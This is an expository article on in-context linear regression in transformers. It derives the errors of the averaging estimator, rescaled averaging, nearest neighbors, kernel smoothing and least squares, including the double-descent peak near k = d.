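# The averaging estimator and least squares as baselines for in-context regression

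## What is in-context regression, and why compare transformers with simple estimators?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to do a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, if a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and ends with another French word, a large language model will usually supply the translation. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that in such cases it is unclear whether the model learned a new task from the examples or only used them to identify a task it already knew from its training text.

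In-context regression removes much of this ambiguity by replacing words with numbers. Researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to read numerical input-output pairs and predict the output for a new input. They choose the rule that generates the pairs, so they know exactly what there is to learn. They can then compare the network's predictions with those of known statistical methods.

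### The task

The standard prompt has the form

(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, ..., x_k, y_k, x_query).

Each input x_i is a list of d numbers, and each output y_i is a single number. The output is y_i = w·x_i, where w is a hidden list of d weights. This means multiplying each coordinate of x_i by the matching weight and adding up the results. All outputs in a prompt use the same w, and each new prompt has a new w. The prompt ends with a query input, x_query, and the model must predict its output, w·x_query.

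When d = 2, if the input (1, 0) has output 3 and the input (1, 1) has output 1, then w must be (3, −2), and the right answer for the query (2, 1) is 4. With only the first example, the second weight could be anything. In general, k examples without noise determine w when k ≥ d, provided that d of the inputs are linearly independent. When k < d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples.

Garg and colleagues draw every coordinate of w, the inputs and the query independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their basic version has no noise. Other work, such as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025), defines the problem with a random error added to each output.

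The word "weights" has two meanings here. The task's weights w change from prompt to prompt and are never included in the model's input. The transformer's own weights are the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and they are the same for every prompt.

Garg and colleagues say a model has learned a class of functions in context, up to error ε, if its average error over random prompts is at most ε. This definition depends only on the model's predictions. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) notes that ordinary least squares can therefore also be viewed as an in-context learner, since it takes a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs. The transformer differs in that an optimizer, not a programmer, found its method by reducing the error over many random prompts.

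The function in this format can also be nonlinear, and *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) uses the format for functions from any broad class. Linear functions are a useful place to start because statisticians already know the right answers for them, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The problem is still not trivial for a network, because the correct prediction is linear in the query but nonlinear in the example inputs, so no fixed linear formula applied to the whole prompt will produce it.

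### How Garg and colleagues trained their model

Most later work starts from the setup of Garg and colleagues, with d = 20. Their network belongs to the family of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. They trained it from scratch without any text, giving it vectors where a language model would receive words. They append 19 zeros to each output y_i to match the length of an input, and a learned linear map then turns every item into a vector of 256 numbers. A dot product with a learned vector turns the network's result back into a single number.

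Training ran for 500,000 steps. At each step the researchers generated 64 new prompts, each with its own w, so training covered 32 million different functions and used each prompt once. A full-length prompt held 41 pairs (2d + 1). The network predicted each output from the pairs before it, so one prompt trained it on every number of examples from 0 to 40. The training loss was the squared error averaged over all these predictions.

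They also used a curriculum that started with only 5 of the 20 coordinates nonzero and 11 pairs per prompt. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two pairs, reaching the full problem after 30,000 steps. The curriculum mainly sped up training. In 50 dimensions, the loss barely fell in 500,000 steps without it. In 20 dimensions, training worked with or without it. The full run took about seven hours on a single graphics card.

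### Layers, heads and attention

A transformer holds one vector for each item in the prompt. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors, so later layers can build on what earlier layers computed. In GPT-2-style models, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so the prediction made at x_i cannot depend on y_i, which comes next.

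An attention head is the unit that does the reading. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query vector Q, a key vector K and a value vector V. (Every position has a query vector in this sense. It is a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt.) The dot product of Q at position t with K at position j is a score for how much t should read from j. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the head's output is

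output_t = Σ_j α_tj V_j, where α_tj = exp(Q_t·K_j/√m) / Σ_r exp(Q_t·K_r/√m)

and m is the length of the key vectors. The exponential makes all the α's positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The output is thus a weighted average of the values. A layer with 8 heads does this 8 times in parallel, with different matrices, and combines the results.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights:

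output_t = (1/k) Σ_j (Q_t·K_j) V_j.

Suppose two examples have scores 2 and −1 and values 3 and 5. Softmax attention (ignoring the √m) gives them weights of about 0.95 and 0.05 and returns about 3.1. Linear attention returns (2·3 − 1·5)/2 = 0.5. The softmax result must lie between 3 and 5, but the linear result can fall outside that range because linear attention's weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

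Theorists favor linear attention because they can work out its behavior exactly. It keeps the pairwise products between inputs that are central to softmax attention but omits the normalization and the fully connected layers, as Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) note in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they and Zhang and colleagues put each x_i in the same position as its y_i, with a 0 in place of the query's output. A single layer can then multiply inputs by their outputs without first having to bring the two together. A result proved for this simplified model may well hold for a full transformer, but that needs checking case by case.

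### Normalized error

Garg and colleagues report the squared difference between the prediction and the true value w·x_query, divided by d and averaged over 1,280 prompts. With this scaling, a predictor that ignores the prompt and always outputs zero scores 1 on average. Its squared error is (w·x_query)², which expands to a sum of terms w_i w_j x_i x_j, where x_i now means the i-th coordinate of the query. Terms with i ≠ j average to zero because the coordinates are independent and have mean 0. Each of the d terms with i = j averages to 1 because w_i² and x_i² both have mean 1, so the average squared error is d before scaling.

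For d = 20, a typical true output is about √20 ≈ 4.5 in size. A normalized error of 0.25 then corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.2, half the size of the true output. A method can score above 1, in which case always predicting zero would give a lower error.

Many methods estimate the weights as ŵ and then predict ŵ·x_query. Because the query is independent of the examples, the same calculation with ŵ − w in place of w shows that the normalized error of these methods is the average of ‖ŵ − w‖²/d, the squared distance per coordinate between the estimated and true weights. With this formula, one can calculate the error of many estimators by hand.

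### Estimators, consistency and the best possible prediction

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Here the data are the k examples and the unknown quantity is w. An estimator is consistent if its guess converges to the true w as the number of examples grows without limit. This is a weak requirement, since least squares meets it even when it uses only every tenth example. It also doesn't determine how large the error is after 20 or 40 examples, which is the range that matters here.

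The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest expected error for a given distribution of tasks and data. For squared error it has a simple description, which Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, use as a reference point: predict the average of the unknown output, given everything in the prompt. To see why, fix a prompt P and let ŷ be any prediction. The expected squared error is then

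E[(y − ŷ)² | P] = Var(y | P) + (E[y | P] − ŷ)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains given the prompt, which no predictor can reduce. The second term is zero exactly when ŷ equals the average. With no examples, each coordinate of w is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best prediction is 0 and the lowest possible normalized error is 1.

Training pushes transformers toward the Bayes-optimal predictor. The training loss is this same squared error, averaged over prompts, so a large enough network that trained perfectly would make Bayes-optimal predictions on prompts like those in training. But the loss depends only on the predictions, not on the procedure that produces them.

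### What a baseline can and cannot show

A baseline is a known method run on the same prompts as the model. Garg and colleagues chose least squares because no method can have a lower expected error on their task. They also included two cruder methods, the averaging estimator and nearest neighbors. The averaging estimator estimates w as the mean of the products x_i y_i, and nearest neighbors predicts the average output of the few examples whose inputs are closest to the query. Both become more accurate with more examples, and neither needs the matrix inverse in the usual formula for least squares.

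The simple estimators are included because they avoid the matrix inverse in least squares. Computing that inverse requires division, as *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out, while linear attention only multiplies and adds, apart from dividing by the number of examples. Garg and colleagues reasoned that the averaging estimator and nearest neighbors might be easier for a transformer to encode. Nearest neighbors closely resembles attention because a softmax head whose scores are high for similar inputs already returns something like the average output of the neighbors. If transformers learned whatever their architecture makes easy, these two estimators would be among the likelier results.

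If a model clearly beats an estimator on the same prompts, it cannot be computing only that estimator, though it might compute the estimator in an early layer and improve on it later. The same reasoning applies to memorization. Garg and colleagues calculated that a network that had stored all 32 million weight vectors from its training, and always picked the one nearest to the true w, would still have a normalized error of about 0.22. A network whose error is well below this must be doing something other than looking up stored vectors.

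When a transformer's predictions match those of least squares, we still don't know how it computes them. The least-squares solution can be found by inverting a matrix, by gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps, or by Newton's iteration, which approximates the inverse in a few large steps. All three give the same predictions if run to convergence. Akyürek and colleagues therefore separate the question of which predictor a transformer resembles from how it arrives at its answers, and treat the second as still open after the first is settled. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) makes the same distinction for machine learning more widely, arguing that a model can reproduce a specialized system's outputs without reproducing its computation.

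Two methods can match in average error and still disagree on almost every prompt. If each has a normalized error of 0.5 and their mistakes are uncorrelated, the average squared difference between their predictions is 1.0 on the same scale, twice the error of either method. Akyürek and colleagues therefore measure the squared difference between the two sets of predictions directly. They also pay particular attention to prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where many weight vectors fit the examples and methods can be distinguished by which one they produce. With plenty of noiseless examples, every accurate method gives nearly the same answer, so agreement there is almost no evidence that two methods work the same way.

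Looking inside the network, the obvious next step, may not identify its algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms passed the same causal tests as explanations of a single network. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no clear consensus had emerged on which algorithm full transformers use for linear regression. The first question is therefore which known estimators trained transformers match, and for what numbers of examples and sizes of network. The second is how far those matches, together with evidence from inside the network, can identify the procedure that produces them.

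## Why does the averaging estimator converge, and why is it inaccurate?

The simplest baseline that makes use of the task being linear is the averaging estimator,

w_avg = (1/k) Σ_i x_i y_i.

Its prediction for the query is w_avg·x_query. Moving the dot product inside the sum gives

ŷ = Σ_i [(x_i·x_query)/k] y_i,

so the prediction is a weighted sum of the example outputs, or labels. A label gets a large weight when its input points in the same direction as the query, and no weight when the two are at right angles. When the input points the opposite way, the weight is negative. This suits a linear function, since the right answer for −x_i is −y_i.

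Least squares also predicts a weighted sum of the labels. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that the least-squares weights contain the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X has one example input per row. Averaging uses 1/k in place of this matrix. With at least d independent examples, this is the only difference between the two methods.

### Why it converges

Consider coordinate j of one product x_i y_i, and write x_ij for coordinate j of example i. With exact labels,

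x_ij y_i = w_j x_ij² + Σ_{l≠j} w_l x_ij x_il.

For standard Gaussian inputs, x_ij² averages to 1, and x_ij x_il averages to 0 when j ≠ l because the coordinates are independent and have mean 0. So x_i y_i equals w on average. A single product can be far from w, but by the law of large numbers the mean of k independent products converges to w as k grows, so the estimator is consistent.

The same argument is shorter in matrix form. Since y_i = x_iᵀw,

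w_avg = S w, where S = (1/k) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

S is a d × d matrix computed from the example inputs alone. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the coordinates, and its other entries are the mean products of pairs of coordinates. As k grows, the diagonal entries tend to one and the others tend to zero, so S tends to the identity matrix and S w tends to w.

Random errors e_i in the labels add the term (1/k) Σ_i x_i e_i to the estimate. If the errors have mean 0 and are independent of the inputs, this term tends to zero as k grows, so the estimator stays consistent.

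### Inputs with unequal spread or correlation

The proof needs inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the inputs instead have mean 0 and covariance matrix Λ, then S tends to Λ, and w_avg tends to Λw instead of w. The matrix Λ lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Zhang and colleagues derive this limit for one step of gradient descent from zero, which gives the same estimate up to a constant factor.

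For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1, and w = (1, 1), the estimator converges to (4, 1). If both variances are 1 but the correlation is 0.5, and w = (1, 0), it converges to (1, 0.5). Even with unlimited examples, it puts a weight of 0.5 on the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output.

Even a change in the scale of the inputs changes what the averaging estimator converges to. *Probing In-Context Learning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reuses the baselines of Garg and colleagues and notes that averaging is consistent for standard Gaussian inputs. It also describes experiments with coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such a coordinate has variance 1/3, so on a linear task with those inputs averaging would converge to w/3.

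Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects the estimator, because Λ⁻¹w_avg tends to Λ⁻¹Λw = w. This is a form of preconditioning, and it requires knowing Λ. A model trained on many prompts with the same Λ could store the correction in its weights. If Λ changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to estimate it from the examples. The natural estimate is S, and S⁻¹w_avg is the least-squares solution whenever S has an inverse.

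### An example in two dimensions

Let w = (1, 2), and let the prompt contain the inputs x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1, 1). Their labels are 1 and 3. These two examples determine w exactly: the label of x_1 gives a first weight of 1, and the label of x_2 then gives a second weight of 2. Averaging, however, gives

w_avg = ½[1·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1)] = (2, 1.5).

For the query (1, −1), the true output is −1, but averaging predicts 0.5. Even the sign is wrong.

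The matrix S shows where the error comes from. Its rows here are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the estimate of the first weight is 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2. The extra 1 comes from the second weight, because the second coordinate is nonzero only in x_2, where the first coordinate is also nonzero, and averaging does not separate their effects. The estimate of the second weight is 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.5. The true weight of 2 is halved because the second coordinate is 0 in one of the two examples, and half of the first weight is added.

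If the inputs had been (√2, 0) and (0, √2), S would have been the identity and averaging would have returned exactly (1, 2). So even on noiseless prompts, its accuracy depends on which example inputs are drawn.

### The error on the standard task

With exact labels, the error in the estimated weights is (S − I)w, where I is the identity matrix. The coordinates of w are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the squared length of this error, averaged over w, is the sum of the squared entries of S − I. The normalized error is the expected value of that sum divided by d.

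Each diagonal entry of S is the mean of k squared standard Gaussians. A squared standard Gaussian has variance 2, so the entry has variance 2/k. Each off-diagonal entry is the mean of k products of two independent standard Gaussians and has variance 1/k. There are d diagonal and d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries, which gives

normalized error = (1/d)[2d/k + d(d − 1)/k] = (d + 1)/k.

For d = 20, this error is 21/k, which is 21 with one example, 2.1 with 10, 1.05 with 20 and 0.525 with 40. Always predicting zero has an error of 1, so plain averaging is worse than ignoring the prompt when there are fewer than 21 examples.

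Garg and colleagues say that their simple baselines do better than the zero predictor but still relatively poorly. Averaging, as they define it, beats the zero predictor only in the right half of their plot, which runs from 0 to 40 examples.

Of the 21 in the numerator, 19 comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are chance correlations between coordinates. The coordinates are uncorrelated in the input distribution, but in a sample of 20 inputs the mean product of two coordinates is typically about 0.22 in size. One such correlation would add little error. But each estimated weight includes the other 19 weights, each multiplied by a chance correlation, and together these terms are about as large as the weight itself.

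The averaging estimator is inaccurate even when the labels are exact. Adding random errors with variance 1 to the labels would raise the normalized error only from 21/k to 22/k, because the other 19 coordinates already act like a much larger source of noise in the estimate of each coordinate.

The same formula also follows from the variance of the prediction. Each product y_i(x_i·x_query) is an unbiased estimate of the right answer. For typical w and x_query in 20 dimensions, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 20.5, while the right answer is only about 4.5 in size. Averaging k estimates reduces the variance from about 420 to 420/k, and dividing by d = 20 gives 21/k.

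### Shrinking the estimate

Much of the error at small k comes from estimates that are too long. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the squared length of w_avg is on average about twice that of w. Multiplying the estimate by a constant c below 1 reduces the error, and a short calculation gives the best c.

The normalized error of c·w_avg is the average of ‖c·w_avg − w‖²/d. Expanding the square gives

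c²[1 + (d + 1)/k] − 2c + 1.

The bracket is the average of ‖w_avg‖²/d, and the term −2c arises because w_avg equals w on average. This is a quadratic in c with its minimum at

c = k/(k + d + 1), where the error is (d + 1)/(k + d + 1).

The result is the rescaled averaging estimator. In 20 dimensions the two versions compare as follows:

| Examples k | Error of plain averaging | Best multiplier | Error of rescaled averaging |
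|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.525 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

Rescaled averaging is better than predicting zero for every k ≥ 1. It is still consistent because its multiplier tends to 1 as k grows. If the multiplier were fixed at its best value for 40 examples, the estimate would converge to about 0.66w rather than w.

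Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, derive the best constant for noisy labels as a ratio of two expected values. For standard Gaussian inputs and weights, and label noise of variance σ², this amounts to multiplying w_avg by k/(k + d + 1 + σ²). *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives the multiplier for long prompts as 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/k), where σ² is the noise variance relative to the variance of the noiseless outputs. In both formulas, the multiplier is smaller when the labels are noisier or the dimension is higher.

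Rescaling changes only the length of the estimate. In the two-dimensional example, the multiple of (2, 1.5) closest to the true weights (1, 2) is (1.6, 1.2), which lowers the squared error from 1.25 to 1. No multiple of (2, 1.5) equals (1, 2), so rescaling can't remove the error entirely. With many examples, rescaling hardly matters. In 20 dimensions, reaching a normalized error of 0.01 takes 2,100 examples with plain averaging and 2,079 with the rescaled version. Only 20 noiseless examples are needed to determine w.

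### When averaging is competitive

Averaging looks so poor here partly because the labels are exact linear functions of the inputs. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*, study the same estimator on a task where each label is +1 or −1. They measure how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the true weights, in the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together. By this measure, least squares without a penalty does better when there are many examples per dimension, but averaging does better when the ratio of examples to dimensions falls below a threshold.

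If each label is the sign of w·x_i, the formula from Taheri and colleagues puts the crossover between averaging and least squares at π/2, or about 1.57 examples per dimension. In 20 dimensions, averaging should then give a better direction with roughly 21 to 31 examples. Reducing the labels to signs acts like noise, and least squares is very sensitive to noise when it has barely enough examples to determine the weights. Taheri and colleagues also note that averaging finds the direction that ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights) approaches as the penalty grows without limit.

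Accuracy also depends on the form of the function. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested averaging and nearest neighbors on functions that map a list of bits to a single bit. On the Majority task, with 28 input bits and 100 points per prompt, averaging was right 80.9% of the time and nearest neighbors 67.8%. On conjunctions, which output 1 only when certain bits have the required values, nearest neighbors scored 81.3% and averaging 68.2%, slightly below the 69.9% of a baseline that ignores the examples. A majority vote depends on a sum over bits, so it is much closer to what averaging assumes than a conjunction is.

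### Nearest neighbors

The nearest-neighbor baseline does not assume linearity. It predicts the mean label of the n examples closest to the query, and comparisons usually use n = 3. It does not estimate w, so consistency here means that its prediction converges to w·x_query.

On the linear task, the mean of the neighbors' labels is w·x̄, where x̄ is the mean of their inputs. The normalized error is therefore the average squared distance between x̄ and the query, divided by d. When the prompt has k ≤ n examples, the method averages all k labels, and the error is 1 + 1/k. With three examples, the error is 1.33, which is again worse than predicting zero.

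The deeper difficulty is that random inputs in 20 dimensions are usually far apart. Two independent standard Gaussian inputs have an average squared distance of 2d = 40, while the average squared distance from the query to the origin is only 20. Among 40 examples, even the nearest typically has a squared distance of about 20 from the query, so copying its label is about as inaccurate as predicting zero.

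Averaging over three neighbors helps because their deviations from the query partly cancel. If we approximate the squared distances by a normal distribution, the error is roughly 0.9 with 10 examples and 0.7 with 40. Nearest neighbors is therefore much more accurate than plain averaging on short prompts, but less accurate at 40 examples. Rescaled averaging is more accurate than both throughout this range.

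Adding examples improves the estimate very slowly. In 20 dimensions, once the neighbors are fairly close to the query, halving their distance from it takes about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many examples.

With noiseless labels, the neighbors eventually get arbitrarily close to the query, and the prediction converges even if n stays at 3. Garg and colleagues therefore correctly describe the baseline as consistent for their task. With noisy labels, the baseline would not be consistent. If the label errors have variance σ², the mean of n labels contains an error of variance σ²/n, and adding examples farther away does not reduce it. With three neighbors, a third of the noise variance always remains. To be consistent in that case, the method must use more neighbors as the prompt grows, while the share of examples it uses shrinks toward zero.

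This baseline may also not be easy for a transformer to encode. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, report that earlier work trained a single softmax attention layer to copy the label of the nearest neighbor. They prove that such a layer cannot always reproduce the majority vote of the three nearest neighbors, or of any larger odd number up to two fewer than the number of examples. Softmax attention weights fall off exponentially as similarity decreases, so the layer can easily pick out the best match, but it is hard for it to weight the top three equally and ignore the fourth. The layer can succeed if it generates intermediate outputs, selecting one neighbor at a time. The proof that it otherwise fails covers only votes between two labels in a one-layer model, so it does not rule out that a 12-layer transformer could average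 three numerical labels.

### Nadaraya–Watson smoothing

Nearest neighbors gives each example either a full share of the prediction or none. Nadaraya–Watson smoothing, which *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) traces to papers by Nadaraya and Watson from 1964, lets the weight fall gradually with distance. With the common Gaussian kernel, the prediction is

ŷ = Σ_i a_i y_i, where a_i = exp(−‖x_i − x_query‖²/2h²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x_j − x_query‖²/2h²).

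The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that nearest neighbors is the special case in which the weight is constant within a radius chosen to include exactly n examples, and zero beyond it.

The weights a_i are positive and add up to 1, as in softmax attention, and this is the main difference from the averaging estimator. If every label in the prompt were 5, a smoother would predict 5, but the averaging estimator would predict something near 0 for a long prompt, since its weights x_i·x_query/k nearly cancel. But a smoother can never predict a value outside the range of the labels in the prompt. In the two-dimensional example, the labels are 1 and 3. With bandwidth h = 1, the smoother predicts about 1.4 for the query (1, −1), and no bandwidth would give the true value of −1.

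Santos and colleagues show that Gaussian smoothing and softmax attention are identical when all query and key vectors have length 1, because the squared distance between two such vectors depends only on their dot product. However, *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* points out that attention can learn which differences between inputs matter, while the standard smoother uses plain geometric distance.

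For the linear task, the smoother's bias has a simple form. With standard Gaussian inputs and a fixed bandwidth, its prediction converges to

w·x_query/(1 + h²)

as the number of examples grows. The prediction is too small because more of the examples lie on the side of the query toward the origin than on the far side, and they pull the average toward zero. With h = 1 the limit is half the right answer.

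A smaller bandwidth reduces this bias but leaves fewer examples with significant weight. Even at h = 1 in 20 dimensions, the weights for a typical query are so uneven that the prediction has about the same variance as an equal-weight average of k/500 examples. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) proves a general lower bound on this variance, proportional to 1/(k h^d) for noisy data. When d = 20, halving the bandwidth multiplies the bound by about a million.

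The alternative is to use a wide bandwidth and multiply the prediction by a constant to undo the shrinkage. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* analyzes a single softmax attention head that does this. Its best bandwidth in d dimensions is about d^(1/4), or 2.1 when d is 20. At the best settings, the paper's approximate error formula implies that the head needs about 2.7 times as many examples as rescaled averaging to reach the same accuracy. In the paper's five-dimensional experiments, a trained one-head model also had a higher error than averaging.

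Fitting a linear function to the weighted examples instead of taking their mean can also remove the bias. *Local Linear Attention* proves that this method, local linear regression, has a smaller bias than Nadaraya–Watson smoothing for smooth functions in general. When the true function is linear, local linear regression has none of this bias at any bandwidth if there are enough examples to fit it, so the bandwidth no longer needs to be small. As the bandwidth grows without limit, all examples get equal weight and the method becomes ordinary least squares with an intercept.

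## When is least squares the best estimator, and when is it not?

Least squares picks the weights that fit the examples best. It minimizes ‖Xw − y‖², where X has one example input per row, as before, and y is the list of labels. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the solution ŵ satisfies

XᵀX ŵ = Xᵀy.

When XᵀX has an inverse, ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Here XᵀX is k times the matrix S from the previous section, and Xᵀy is k times the averaging estimate. The factors of k cancel, which leaves

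ŵ = S⁻¹ w_avg.

The two methods differ only by the factor S⁻¹, which corrects for correlations and unequal spread among the inputs in the prompt, including those that arise by chance. With exact labels, w_avg = Sw, so multiplying by S⁻¹ recovers w. In the earlier two-dimensional example, averaging gave (2, 1.5) instead of (1, 2). The rows of S⁻¹ are (2, −2) and (−2, 4), so the corrected weights are 2·2 − 2·1.5 = 1 and −2·2 + 4·1.5 = 2.

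### Fewer examples than dimensions

When k < d, XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples. The general formula uses the pseudoinverse, written with a plus sign:

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy.

The pseudoinverse inverts the matrix along the directions that the inputs span and gives zero along all others. The result is the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, called the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the only example is the input (1, 1) with label 3. Every w whose coordinates add up to 3 fits, and the shortest is (1.5, 1.5).

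For a single example x with label y, averaging estimates w as yx, while least squares gives yx/‖x‖². Both estimates point in the same direction, but in 20 dimensions ‖x‖² is about 20, so the averaging estimate is about 20 times too long, which is why its normalized error is 21 with one example.

*Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that gradient descent also reaches the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero. Each gradient is a linear combination of the example inputs, so the estimate stays in their span, and the only exact fit in that span is the one with the smallest norm. A method can therefore find this solution without computing a pseudoinverse or comparing the norms of different solutions.

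With exact labels, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of w onto the span of the inputs. It contains everything about w that the examples reveal and nothing else. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive its error from a symmetry. Standard Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so k of them span a random k-dimensional subspace. On average, this subspace captures a share k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. The rest of w is missing from the estimate, so

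normalized error = 1 − k/d for k ≤ d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

In 20 dimensions, each example lowers the error by 0.05 until it reaches exactly 0 at the twentieth.

### Why the shortest solution is the right one

Choosing the shortest solution is optimal here because of how the task draws w. We can write w as the sum of a part inside the span of the inputs and a part at right angles to it. The examples determine the first part exactly. The second part has no effect on any label in the prompt, and it is independent of the first because the coordinates of w are independent standard Gaussians in every rotated coordinate system. Its average given the prompt is therefore still zero. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the average of w given the prompt, which is just the first part, and this is the minimum-norm solution.

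Akyürek and colleagues suggest this zero-centered Gaussian as a reason a model trained on such tasks would favor the minimum-norm solution. If w were instead centered on some vector w_0 with the same spread in every direction, the best estimate would be the exact fit closest to w_0. If some coordinates of w varied more than others, the best estimate would attribute more of an ambiguous label to those coordinates.

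For d = 20 and exact labels, the normalized errors compare as follows:

| Examples k | Zero prediction | Averaging | Rescaled averaging | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.34 | 0 |

Rescaled averaging needs 21 examples to reach the error that least squares has with 10, and no finite number of examples brings its error to zero. The two are almost equally accurate on very short prompts, and with one example the error is 0.955 for rescaled averaging and 0.950 for least squares. The gap grows with each example up to the twentieth and then slowly shrinks, so prompts with about 20 examples are best for telling from average error which of the two a model resembles.

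### What noise changes

If each label also has an independent Gaussian error with variance σ², and predictions are still measured against the noiseless w·x_query, the error of averaging becomes (d + 1 + σ²)/k. The label errors add σ²/k to the sampling error derived earlier.

Least squares has no sampling error once k ≥ d, so all of its error comes from the noise. The variance of one estimated weight is σ² divided by a squared length. To find this length, take the column of X that holds the matching coordinate of every input, and remove whatever a combination of the other d − 1 columns can reproduce. The column has k entries, and removing the others leaves k − d + 1 dimensions, so the squared length averages k − d + 1. The average of its reciprocal is somewhat larger, at 1/(k − d − 1). This gives

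normalized error of least squares = σ²/(k − d − 1) for k ≥ d + 2,

in agreement with the exact result that Belkin and colleagues prove.

For d = 20 and σ² = 1, the error is 22/k for averaging and 1/(k − 21) for least squares. To reach an error of 0.01, averaging needs 2,200 examples and least squares needs 121. The ratio of examples needed approaches 22 as the target error shrinks.

In general this ratio is 1 + (d + 1)/σ², so averaging compares better with least squares when the labels are noisy, because its sampling error then matters less relative to the label noise. At σ² = 20, where the noise has the same variance as the noiseless outputs, averaging needs about twice as many examples as least squares in the long run. At σ² = 0.25 it needs 85 times as many.

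With more than d + 1 examples, least squares and plain averaging have equal error at k = d + 1 + σ², and least squares is more accurate beyond that point. Their error there is exactly 1, the same as that of always predicting zero. Plain averaging is therefore more accurate than least squares only where predicting zero would be at least as good as averaging. The rescaled version is better than predicting zero for every prompt with at least one example, because its error with noise is (d + 1 + σ²)/(k + d + 1 + σ²), which is below 1.

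### Why the error peaks when k is close to d

With noisy labels, adding examples can make least squares worse. Below k = d − 1, the exact error from Belkin and colleagues has two parts:

normalized error = (1 − k/d) + σ² (k/d)/(d − k − 1).

The first part is the share of w that the examples don't reveal, and it shrinks as k grows. The second part is the effect of noise, and it grows. For d = 20 and σ² = 1, the total changes as follows:

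- It falls from 0.95 with one example to 0.44 with 15.
- It rises to 1.0 with 18 examples.
- It is infinite with 19, 20 and 21 examples.
- It comes back down to 1.0 with 22 examples, 0.5 with 23 and 0.053 with 40.

Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The name originally described how error changes as a model gains parameters while the amount of data stays fixed. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studies the case where the number of examples grows instead. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives the peak for high-dimensional inputs with independent coordinates from a broad class of distributions, not just Gaussian ones.

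Nakkiran explains the peak by looking at which weight vectors fit the data. With few examples, many vectors fit the noisy labels exactly, and some are short. With k = d, only one vector fits exactly, and it usually has to be very long to fit the noise. When k is much larger than d, no vector can fit all the noise, and the errors largely average out.

The twentieth example in 20 dimensions shows how this happens. The first 19 inputs span all directions but one, and the new input's component in the missing direction, g, is a standard Gaussian number. Least squares estimates the weight in that direction by subtracting the contribution of the other 19 directions from the new label and dividing the remainder by g. This also divides any error in the remainder by g. When g = 0.1, the error becomes ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large. Values of g near zero are common enough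 that the average of 1/g² is infinite.

Each prompt still has a finite error, and an experiment that averages over a thousand prompts will show a tall peak whose height depends heavily on a few of them. But typical errors are also large. With 20 examples, the inputs' squared components along the direction they cover least add up to less than about 0.015 in half of all prompts, compared with an average of 20 for a direction chosen in advance. For such a prompt, noise of variance 1 gives an expected normalized error of at least 3.3.

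Plain averaging has an error of 1.1 at k = 20 and is more accurate than least squares for k from 19 to 21. Rescaled averaging has an error of 0.52 at k = 20 and is more accurate than least squares for k from 17 to 23.

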